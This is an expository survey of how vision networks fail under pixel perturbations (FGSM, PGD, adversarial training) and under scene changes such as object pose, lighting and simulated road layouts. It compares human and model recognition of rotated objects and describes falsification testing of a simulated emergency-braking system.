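# Changes to the scene and changes to the pixels as causes of failure in machine vision

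## Two kinds of image change that make vision systems fail

Machine vision is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program takes in an image and outputs, for example, the name of an object, the position of a car or the angle at which to steer. Most such programs today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that training tunes on labelled images. A network that labels nearly all of its test images correctly can still fail when the image changes. Researchers either alter the scene in front of the camera (the pose of an object, the weather, the lighting, the layout of a road) or leave the scene alone and make a small, bounded change to the pixels of the finished picture.

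For a failure caused by pixels, take a small network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained to read handwritten digits. It got 99.2% of the evaluation images right. They then let every pixel move by up to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and used the network's own weights to choose which way each pixel should go. Accuracy fell to 6.4%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. A budget of 0.3 does not erase the digit. A black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can sink no lower than 0.7, so the strokes still stand out from the ground. (Above 0.5, as the paper points out, an attacker could turn the whole image a uniform grey, and then any classifier would fail.)

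*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes failures caused by changes to the scene. It reports a simulation of a car with automatic emergency braking, in which Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, detects obstacles in camera images and a controller brakes to keep the car at least two metres from them. The researchers generated road pictures containing another car, varying its distance, its side-to-side position and the brightness of the picture. Inception-v3 got some of the pictures wrong. In one of these, the other car was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the mistake could bring the two cars within two metres of each other.

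The right answer stayed the same in both experiments, because the digit was still the same digit and the car was still a car. Researchers call an input an adversarial example when someone has found it by search, a model gets it wrong, and the right answer has not changed. One line of work searches through changes to the scene, and the other searches through changes to the pixels.

### Searching among pixels

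A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Here x is that list of numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and δ is a list of changes to add to it. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe the three norms in common use. L0 is the number of entries that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest change to any one entry.

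A pixel perturbation is a δ whose norm stays within a fixed budget, ε. All the images within the budget make up the norm ball around x. This is an ordinary ball under L2 but a cube under L∞, because each value may move up or down by ε independently of the others. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a typical budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each one by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

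Inside the ball the attacker wants the image on which the network does worst. The yardstick is the loss L(θ, x, y), the same quantity that training drives down. It is small when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a high probability, and large otherwise. So the attack is the problem

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

An exact solution is usually out of reach, and attackers approximate one with the gradient, a list of 150,528 slopes that give the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Over a short distance the loss changes by roughly the sum of slope times change. Since the L∞ budget applies to each value separately, the best move under this approximation is to push every value by the full ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative:

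δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method, the attack that produced the 6.4% above. Changes too faint to notice can have a large effect because the total gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values of 150,528 slopes, so the small contributions add up.

The slopes change as the image moves, though, so one long step can go astray. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

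1. Start from a random image inside the norm ball.
2. Compute the slope of the loss at every pixel value of the current image.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the budget. (This is the projection. In practice the attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 1.)
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

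Suppose one pixel value starts at 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the random start moves the value to 103 and the slope stays positive, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, which is over budget, so the projection returns it to 108. The word "descent" is a little misleading because the attack increases the loss by descending on its negative.

Gradient ascent like this can stop at a local maximum instead of the highest loss. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their results are good evidence about where gradient-based searches end, but they acknowledge that the results do not rule out an isolated image with a much higher loss.

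Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training picks the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The attack corresponds to the inner maximum, and training to the outer minimum. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, and repeats. On CIFAR10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues obtained a network with 87.3% accuracy on unchanged images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels. A network of the same type reached 95.2% on unchanged images after ordinary training. The defence therefore lowered accuracy on unchanged images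 by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. The choice of attack during training also mattered. With a large budget, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to recognise its limited output and gained no resistance to PGD.

If the worst-case loss really is small, no image in the ball can fool the network. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover images outside the ball. Mądry and colleagues intended the ball to approximate the set of images that look alike to a person, and they suggested that later research explore fuller notions of similarity.

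### Searching among scenes

A scene attack starts before there is an image. Let s be a list of scene parameters, numbers or options that describe the world in front of the camera: an object's angle, the camera's height, the hour, the cloud cover. Let g be a renderer, a program that turns such a list into a picture, so that x = g(s). The search is then

maximise L(θ, g(s), y(s)) over all s in S,

where S is the set of allowed scenes, usually a lowest and a highest value for each parameter. The label depends on s because moving things about can change the right answer; a car that has left the frame is no longer there to detect. In a pixel attack the small budget is supposed to keep the label fixed. Here the person who sets the ranges has to take care of it.

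Changing the scene involves far fewer variables than changing the pixels. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) tested an object detector on rendered street scenes by varying eight parameters, whereas a pixel attacker can vary 150,528 values. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to begin. The tester picks scenes at random, renders them and checks whether the network fails. In the emergency-braking work, Dreossi and colleagues refined this with low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads the points more evenly, with fewer gaps and clumps. But even with only eight parameters, testing every combination of ten settings for each would take a hundred million pictures.

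Optimisation makes better use of the trials because it uses the scores of past scenes to choose the next ones. It needs no access to the internals of the renderer or the network. Hamdi and colleagues sampled scenes uniformly, kept those on which the system scored lowest, and trained a second network to produce more scenes like them. This gives a distribution of failures, which is more useful for diagnosis than a single failed image.

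Gradients work too, provided that the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it can report how each pixel responds to each parameter. The chain rule then gives the slope of the loss for parameter j:

∂L/∂sⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂sⱼ).

A pixel attack uses the first factor. The second comes from the renderer, and most simulators do not supply it, so Hamdi and colleagues treated theirs as a black box. The formula also shows that a pixel attacker can follow the slopes in any of 150,528 directions, while a scene attacker with eight parameters can move only in the eight directions those parameters control.

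### One definition for both

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a definition general enough to cover both searches. Given an input x, the adversary must find an x′ that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, satisfies a distance constraint (typically that some measure μ(x, x′) is at most α), and produces a target behaviour, meaning a change of at least β in what the model does. If such an x′ exists, the model has failed at x.

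| | Pixel perturbation | Scene variation |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible inputs | Any array of pixel values | Only pictures that the renderer can make from an allowed scene |
| Distance | A norm of the pixel change, at most ε | A measure on the scene parameters |
| Target behaviour | A high loss or a wrong label | A high loss or a wrong label; in some work, a breach of a requirement on the whole system |

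The fundamental difference, shown in the top row, is which images each kind of change can produce. Most images in a norm ball contain a fine speckle that no camera or renderer would produce. Smoothly varying eight scene parameters produces images that form at most an eight-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and most of that surface lies well outside the ball. The two sets of images overlap only near the original.

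The lower rows can match, but often do not. In the scene-based work that Dreossi and colleagues fit into their definition, the distance is used to keep the failures found different from one another, and the target is a run in which the whole simulated system breaks its specification. Someone who compares a pixel attack on a classifier with a scene attack on a braking system therefore changes all three conditions at once and cannot tell which one caused a difference in the results.

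Some attacks belong partly to both categories. *AdvScene* (2026) studies adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker designs to mislead a network and places in the scene. It fixes a patch in a reconstructed scene and then varies nine properties of the view, including yaw, elevation and focal scale. Patches often worked less well from other views than from the one they were designed for.

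### Small in norm and small in meaning

As a worked example shows, a scene change that barely alters what an image means to people can still be large in norm, so the norm ball may not cover it.

In a 224-by-224 picture filled with vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, a camera movement that shifts the picture sideways by one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. All 150,528 values change by 1, so the L∞ distance is 1 and the L2 distance is √150,528, or about 388. These are the largest distances possible between images of this size, yet a person sees the same fine stripes before and after. A pixel attacker is usually limited to changing each value by at most 8/255. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 distance of 388 × 8/255, or about 12, so the one-pixel shift is about 32 times as large as the largest change the attacker can make.

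Real photographs are less extreme, but the gap remains. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32-by-32 photographs that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated, after which a network mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The altered versions were at least 15.83 from the originals in L2 distance, out of a possible 55.43. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74 at that image size. Adversarial training within that budget gives no guarantee about such pictures. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) cites evidence that models hardened against L∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. Other researchers have since treated these changes as a separate class of bounded perturbations.

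Images that are close in norm can also look different to people. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three online studies, one for each norm, and asked them to label small images. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and some saw images altered within the same distance but designed to mislead people too. When about 4% of the pixels in a digit were changed, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, people named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. Closeness in norm is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues caution that the changes in earlier papers' adversarial examples may still be invisible to people, because the methods that produced them were designed to fool only the network.

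Habit explains much of the norm's popularity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and reports that half of the 27 that used pixel norms, all with over 100 citations, did so because other papers had. Failures inside the ball are still failures, since a network should not change its answer when a picture looks unchanged. But a network with no failures inside the ball may still fail when the camera moves a little.

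### Scenes written as programs

A search over scenes needs some account of which scenes are possible. Drawing every parameter at random does badly here. Place twelve cars on a road uniformly at random and some will face sideways, while others will occupy the same space. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, dealt with this by having the tester write a scenario program, a short program that defines a probability distribution over scenes. Their language for it, also called Scenic, looks like this in the notation of the extended version that Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, published a year later:

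```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-4, 4), Range(15, 30)),
    facing Range(-10, 10) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The first line creates a car and sets the camera to look out from it. Since the line gives no position, Scenic uses the default for cars, which is a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The next line adds another car 15 to 30 metres ahead and up to 4 metres to either side. The last line turns that second car up to ten degrees from the direction of the road. Each run of the program draws new values and sends a complete scene to a simulator for rendering. The tester can also add constraints, for instance to reject scenes that make no sense.

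A user can test a network in fog by writing a program that describes foggy scenes and sampling a thousand scenes from it. To investigate a single failure, the user can describe that scene in a program and vary one parameter at a time to see which ones affect whether the network fails. The 2020 version can also pass parameters to VerifAI, a companion tool that directs the search by shifting the distribution towards values that have led to failures.

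The program is convenient, but it also limits what anyone can find with it. The three lines above will never produce a car stranded across the lane, so sampling from them cannot show whether the network can detect one.

### What a network may be relying on

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, Fremont and colleagues studied a car detector trained on images captured during random driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It did markedly worse when one car partly hid another. When they raised the share of training images with overlapping cars, without changing the size of the training set, the detector did much better on such images and no worse on ordinary ones. This suggests that the make-up of the training data caused the weakness.

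A spurious feature is one that often appears with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. If nearly every training photograph of a cow includes a meadow, a network can do well in training by detecting grass, and then miss a cow on a beach.

A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the right answer but that a small change to the pixels can reverse. For example, cat fur in photographs might carry a faint ripple of two brightness levels out of 255, and dog fur a different one. A network may use the ripple to tell cats from dogs in new photographs. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can erase the cat's ripple and add the dog's.

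That attacker cannot turn grass into sand by changing each value by at most eight levels, so a pixel test may miss a network's dependence on grass. A rendered cow on a beach would expose it. The ripple is the reverse case, because a small pixel change can remove it but turning the animal round might leave it intact. A feature can also be both spurious and non-robust. If all the cat pictures had come from one camera and the ripple were a quirk of its sensor, PGD and a change of camera would each reveal the problem. Adversarial training discourages features that a small pixel change can reverse, whether or not they determine the answer. It gives a network no direct reason to stop relying on grass, and experiments with image backgrounds test whether it even increases that reliance.

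It is an open question, which experiments could answer, whether scene changes expose a reliance on spurious features and a fragility under new conditions that research on pixel robustness misses. If scene changes expose different flaws from pixel changes, networks hardened by adversarial training should fail on altered scenes about as often as ordinary networks, and repairs made with rendered scenes should give little protection against PGD. If both kinds of change expose the same underlying flaw, a network that improves on one test should also improve on the other.

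The tests may also serve different purposes, and ranking them may be a mistake. Hamdi and colleagues observe that pixel attacks are less likely to occur naturally than changes of viewpoint, lighting or street layout. This difference matters to an engineer worried about next winter's roads, but hardly at all to one worried about sabotage. Dreossi and colleagues largely take this view of the tests in the 2018 paper. They would put scene changes first in design and analysis, but still consider arbitrary pixel changes worth studying for security. Their view is compatible with either of the other answers, because two tests with different uses may or may not reveal the same weakness. To find out, someone would have to test the same network both ways and count failures the same way.

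## Familiar objects in unusual poses

A single object against a plain background is one of the simplest scenes to vary. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought digital models of familiar objects, including a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench. They moved and turned the models in front of a virtual camera and recorded how an image classifier labelled them. The classifier was Inception-v3, which Dreossi and colleagues also used in their braking simulation. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Inception-v3 is now very old, but later researchers reused the method, and some questions the experiment raised are still open.

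### The objects and the search

The researchers bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best: 20 vehicles and 10 other objects that a car might encounter near a road, such as a traffic light and a German shepherd. Six parameters set each object's pose. Three move the object sideways, up or down, and nearer or farther, and the other three rotate it. Yaw turns it left or right, as a car turns when it steers, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. The researchers used a uniform grey background because classifiers can sometimes guess the label from the background alone.

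A network might fail on a rendered picture only because the picture is unrealistic. To check for this, Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object upright in 36 ordinary views, from twelve directions and at three distances. Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of these images correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so it could recognise the rendered objects in their usual poses.

The researchers compared three ways of finding a pose that produces a chosen wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in random sampling, and they ran each method 50 times per target.

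- Random search, narrowed by distance, tries ten random poses at each of 30 distances, picks the two most promising distances and then draws random poses between them. It reached the target label in 78% of runs for the median pair of object and target.
- Finite differences estimate the slope of the loss by rendering the scene twice for each parameter w, once with w slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered: ∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001. The search takes a small step down the slope, to make the target label more likely, and repeats this 100 times. It reached the target in 92% of runs.
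- A differentiable renderer supplies the slopes directly, through the chain rule. This method reached the target in only 32% of runs.

The method with built-in gradients did worst. Its renderer only approximates the gradients, and Alcorn and colleagues found the approximations noisy. Its lighting and image quality also differed from those of the main renderer, so they warn against comparing the 32% directly with the other two figures. The 78% slightly overstates how well random search performs, because the target labels were all ones that random search had already found. Still, random search can often succeed when there are only six parameters.

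### Failure over most of the pose space

In the main measurement, the researchers sampled a million random poses of each object at each of three light levels. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly. The figure was 3.48% for the school bus, 0.29% for the jeep and 49.88% for the umbrella. Across the 30 objects, the wrong answers included 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, 797 of them at least once with a confidence above 0.7.

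Alcorn and colleagues then took 100 poses of each object that the network had recognised and changed one parameter at a time, drawing 100 new values for each. A new pitch made the network fail 83% of the time, a new roll 81% and a new yaw 69%. The smallest change that caused a failure had a median of about 8 degrees for pitch, 9 for roll and 10 for yaw. These angles were measured from random poses that the network had recognised rather than from the standard front view, and many of those poses may already have been near the limit of what it could recognise.

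Other networks also failed on the poses that fooled Inception-v3. For each object, the researchers took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and gave them to AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. For the median object, AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. AlexNet's error rate is weak evidence that the failures transfer between networks, because it also got 99.67% of random poses wrong. The networks' agreement on wrong labels is stronger evidence. With 1,000 labels to choose from, AlexNet chose the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

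The test on YOLOv3 is more informative because this network was trained on a different collection of photographs and for a different task, object detection. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but was correct on 81.03% of those that Inception-v3 had recognised with confidence. The two networks therefore failed on many of the same poses.

### Biased photographs or fragile networks

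Alcorn and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the transfer, and both could be true. The first is that people photograph buses from the front or side, with the wheels on the ground, so the networks' training photographs don't include other poses. Being upright would then be a spurious feature, like the grass in the photographs of cows. The second is that the networks are fragile even for poses close to those in the training photographs.

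In support of the first hypothesis, the researchers compared a selection of failed poses with the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same category and found no close match. However, they measured closeness with AlexNet's internal features, and a network that does not recognize an overturned bus as a bus might also fail to match it with a photograph of one. The small rotations that caused failures are some evidence for the second hypothesis, subject to the reservation about starting points.

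The obvious remedy is to train on the missing poses. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 30 new categories, one for each object, with 1,300 misclassified renderings in each. They tested it on a million random poses of each training object and of seven new objects from the same categories as seven of the training objects.

| Median share of pictures | Before retraining | After retraining |
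|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors on the 7 held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with confidence above 0.7, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with confidence above 0.7, held-out objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

AlexNet had learned to recognise 30 particular digital models from nearly any side, but very little of this carried over to other models in the same category. It mostly failed to recognise another vehicle of the same kind upside down, which it should have been able to do if it had learned what that kind of vehicle looks like upside down.

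But the training set made this outcome likely. It showed the same bus from 1,300 angles rather than many different buses, and a network can tell 30 models apart by colour or surface pattern without learning their shapes. The researchers add that AlexNet may have used the grey background to separate the new categories from the old ones. They suspect that training on many more objects would help, but they had no large collection of good models to test this with. The network that Mądry and colleagues hardened on CIFAR10 with pixel-based adversarial training had the advantage of seeing thousands of different cats, and it kept some of its resistance on new photographs.

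### What the 3% counts

The 3.09% is an average over a range of poses the researchers chose, and a different range would have given a different number. In the set-up for the differentiable renderer, the object was between 2 and 30 units from the camera, and the researchers matched this set-up to the main one as closely as they could. If the main set-up used the same distances, about 79% of its random poses put the object more than 8 units away, the farthest distance in the check with ordinary views. An object at 30 units covers about 7% of the image area it covers at 8.

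The orientations were just as unlike ordinary photographs. When pitch and roll are drawn evenly from the full circle, only about one pose in 18 leaves an object within 30 degrees of upright on both. Together with the distance calculation, this means that roughly 1% of the samples show the object nearly upright and no farther away than in the check. A network that recognised only those samples would have scored about 1%, so a score of 3.09% is compatible with a network that handles ordinary views well and also recognises some less ordinary ones.

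Some views are also hard for any observer. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which examines nine image networks, distinguishes accidental viewpoints from uncommon ones. A painting seen nearly edge-on is an accidental view because the angle hides its structure, while a cushion seen from an odd side is only an uncommon view. Random sampling of viewpoints mixes the two kinds, and only failures on uncommon views clearly indicate a weakness in the network.

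The labels also lower the score. ImageNet has separate categories for jeeps, moving vans, beach wagons, minivans and minibuses, so a person who called the minivan a beach wagon would be marked wrong. Those five objects had the lowest scores of the 30, all below 1%.

But distance and labels cannot explain everything. When the researchers changed only the pitch, the object stayed at the same distance and the network still failed 83% of the time. They also ran the random sampling on five balls. Inception-v3 got only 4 to 5% of the pictures wrong for three footballs, and 47 to 48% for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, where its wrong answers were often reasonable ones such as "golf ball". A football looks much the same from every side, so this is what one would expect if orientation were the main problem. (Alcorn and colleagues caution that the footballs' distinctive black and white pattern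 might be the reason instead.)

"Strike (with) a Pose" does not report how people do on the same pictures. A proper baseline would show people objects in poses drawn at random from the same range and have them choose from the same list of labels. People would presumably miss many of the tiny, distant objects and confuse one type of van with another. The gap between their score and the network's would measure the network's weakness better than its 97% error rate does.

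### Rotation by itself

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, came closer to isolating the effect of rotation. They chose 17 objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within ten degrees of upright. They then turned each object around one axis at a time, without changing its size, and tested 38 networks. Beyond ten degrees, accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average, and all the networks did worst when the object was turned by 90 degrees.

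The best network, a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million images, lost 14.5 points, and the worst lost 45.5. More training data generally helped, but the architecture and training objective mattered little. This fits the hypothesis about biased photographs, since a larger collection is likely to contain more odd views. Size was not the only factor, however, because networks trained on 3.6 billion images did no better than the best EfficientNet. That EfficientNet had also trained on flat images rotated by software, which made it very robust when a whole picture was rotated but did not fully protect it when an object turned in depth.

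Networks did worse when changes were combined. When Abbas and Deny turned objects around all three axes and also varied their size, accuracy fell 24.5 to 78.2 points from its level on ordinary views. For most networks, they could predict accuracy after both changes by multiplying the accuracies after each change alone. For example, a network that gets 80% right after rotation and 50% right after a change of size would get about 40% right after both. This helps explain why Alcorn and colleagues, who varied everything at once, got such a low figure.

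Two thirds of the pictures had natural backgrounds, so the experiment could also detect a reliance on the surroundings that a plain grey background would hide. The weaker networks evidently relied on the background, since they did better when it stayed upright while the object turned, and worse when only the background turned. The best networks instead did better when the background turned with the object, and better still on turned objects with no natural background, so an upright street behind an overturned bus seems to have made the bus harder for them to recognise.

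Accuracy fell less on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 images from videos that people had filmed while walking around household and street objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on photographs with mostly standard views, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on both. Abbas and Deny point out that people walking around a bench do not film it from below. This smaller drop is therefore probably a better guide to everyday use than to accidents and other rare events.

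### People and networks on the same pictures

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured how well people recognize rotated objects, providing a baseline for machines. They rendered objects from 51 ImageNet categories, both upright and rotated, without a background, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. Some pictures stayed up until the person answered, which took two seconds on average. Others appeared for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise that interrupts the brain's processing of the image.

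The researchers gave the same choices to five image classifiers and seven vision-language models, which process both images and text. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
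| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

So rotation alone caused few errors for people who had time to look, but many for most of these networks. The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the rotated poses were ones that the best EfficientNet had got wrong, and its wrong answer served as the false option. But even on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers averaged only 80.0%, while people scored nearly 100%. The vision-language models had an advantage over the classifiers because they were given both names before answering and could check for features of each. Claude 3 Opus may have scored below chance partly because any reply other than the two options was marked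 wrong.

When people saw the images for 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers but made mistakes on different pictures. Ollikka and colleagues measured error consistency, which Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe as a test of whether people and machines find the same images hard. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each observer is right. The classifiers agreed with one another much more than with people. All five mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, whereas most people saw from its overall structure that it could not be one. People who saw the images only briefly had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the classifiers did not, presumably because they picked up the fine markings. The researchers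 infer that people rely more on structure and networks more on detail, though they acknowledge that confirming this would require an experiment that varies texture and shape separately.

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) covered 100 digital objects with misleading textures, such as putting a butterfly's surface on an elephant, and showed each object to people and neural networks with and without shading. Shading helped people mainly when objects faced away from them, where it reveals shape that the outline conceals, but it helped networks most with ordinary views. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. They tested older types of network, such as ResNet-50, so the result may not hold for large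 vision-language models.

In real photographs, odd poses usually come with odd surroundings. ObjectNet is a collection of 50,000 pictures of household objects, deliberately photographed at strange angles and in strange places. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, report that older networks fell from about 70% accuracy on ImageNet to about 30% on ObjectNet. They also report that cropping the pictures to the object recovered 20 to 30% in earlier work, so a good part of the loss was not due to pose. They tested people on 600 of the photographs with ten possible answers, and people scored 86% after 50 milliseconds and 92% after 200. CoCa, a model trained on images and text together, matched people's accuracy at 200 milliseconds and did slightly better than they did at 50.

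### Vision-language models and the question of how far an object has turned

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on poses that Ollikka and colleagues had selected by testing EfficientNet, which recognised some of them and not others. They did not look for poses that were hard for Gemini, and searching for a specific model's failures usually finds more of them than testing it on a fixed set of pictures. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran such a search on vision-language models in *AdvDreamer Unveils*. Their method starts from a single natural photograph and looks for a change in the object's three-dimensional position that makes the models answer wrongly. They reproduced some of these failures with physical objects and found that they persisted against different backgrounds.

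Most viewpoint tests from 2025 and 2026 measure whether a model can tell if an object has turned, how far it has turned, or which side is the front, rather than whether the model can name it. Models have improved on some of these tasks. *VISTA* (2026) includes a small test on ten household appliances and their parts, 68 items in all, in which GPT-4o identified the front 55.88% of the time and GPT-5.4 92.65%. In an earlier test by Ollikka and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly named 84.8% of the rotated objects, so a model can be fairly good at naming objects in odd poses and still poor at telling which way they face.

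In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 vision-language models detected an object's rotation 87.8% of the time on average, and the strongest were nearly perfect. The models estimated the angle much less reliably, and their answers tended to cluster around a few standard angles. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 scored over 60 points lower on three-dimensional rotation puzzles than on similar two-dimensional ones. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for slightly older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They matched people at comparing sizes in a single picture, but none exceeded 70% on questions that required combining several views, while people scored over 90%.

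A model's low scores on unusual views can partly reflect a bias toward one answer. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) asked models whether an engineering drawing and a rendered part matched. For every model except Gemini, accuracy on matching pairs was lowest when the part appeared from above or below. But the models were also more likely to answer "no" for those views, which explains part of the drop and improved their accuracy on pairs that did not match. People also do worse when the viewpoint changes. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), which tests memory for the layout of a landscape, people scored 100% from the original viewpoint and 75% from the opposite side.

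Alcorn and colleagues had suggested that networks would benefit from built-in information about three dimensions. The newer results do not settle how much of this information a network needs to name objects. A model that has seen buses from enough sides could name one in almost any position without working out how it has turned, which would explain why models can name objects well but estimate their angles poorly. Networks do seem to hold some information about rotation. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, examined the internal signals of several image networks layer by layer and found that the middle layers were better for matching rotated objects than the final ones. *Rotated, but How Far?* likewise found that vision-language models did not fully use the rotation information that could be recovered from their internal signals,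 and that less of it could be recovered for finer angles.

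## Cars in simulated streets: which errors matter and what sets them off

An image classifier in a car is one part of a larger machine, and some of its mistakes don't affect how the car moves. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia developed a way to search for the mistakes that do, and tried it on the simulated emergency brake whose classifier overlooked both a distant car and a near one.

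Their method is a form of falsification, which means searching simulated conditions for a run in which a system breaks a stated requirement. A computer has to be able to check the requirement, so the researchers write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for properties of quantities that change over time. The rule that a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle becomes

G[0,T] ( distance(t) ≥ 2 ),

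where G means "at every moment", here from time 0 to time T. Each run then has a specification margin, a number saying how far the run was from breaking the requirement. For this rule, it is the smallest value that distance(t) − 2 takes during the run. A car that comes no closer than 5 metres has a margin of 3, and one that comes within 1.5 metres has a margin of −0.5. (The literature calls this number "robustness", but it does not measure resistance to pixel perturbations.) A negative margin is a breach, so a search program can look for breaches by driving the margin down.

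Dreossi and colleagues use the 2-metre rule as their example in the 2018 paper, but their simulations used a weaker rule, that the distance must always stay above zero. Breaking that rule means a collision.

### Searching where an error can cause a crash

In the simulation, a car approaches a stationary one, starting at up to 40 miles an hour and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres. Farther out, the brake relies on a camera and a classifier for its warning. Each picture consists of 1.8 million numbers, far too many to search together with every speed and distance. Dreossi and colleagues therefore split the search:

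1. Assume perfect perception. Run the simulation as if the classifier were always right, and record the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
2. Assume wholly wrong perception. Run it again as if the classifier were always wrong, and record the safe starts again.
3. Take the difference. The starts that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2 make up the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's answer can decide whether the car crashes.
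4. Sample pictures that belong to this region, varying the other car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness, and note which ones the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the full simulation on those errors and compute the margin.

The first three steps need no pictures, because only speed and distance vary. Step 1 also sets aside the crashes that no classifier could prevent, which can be common. In a separate experiment, Fremont and colleagues tested a simulated driver that had no vision component. It had to turn right at a junction while another car ran a red light. In 2,000 runs on each of two maps, it came within 5 metres of the other car about 21% of the time on one map and 17% on the other.

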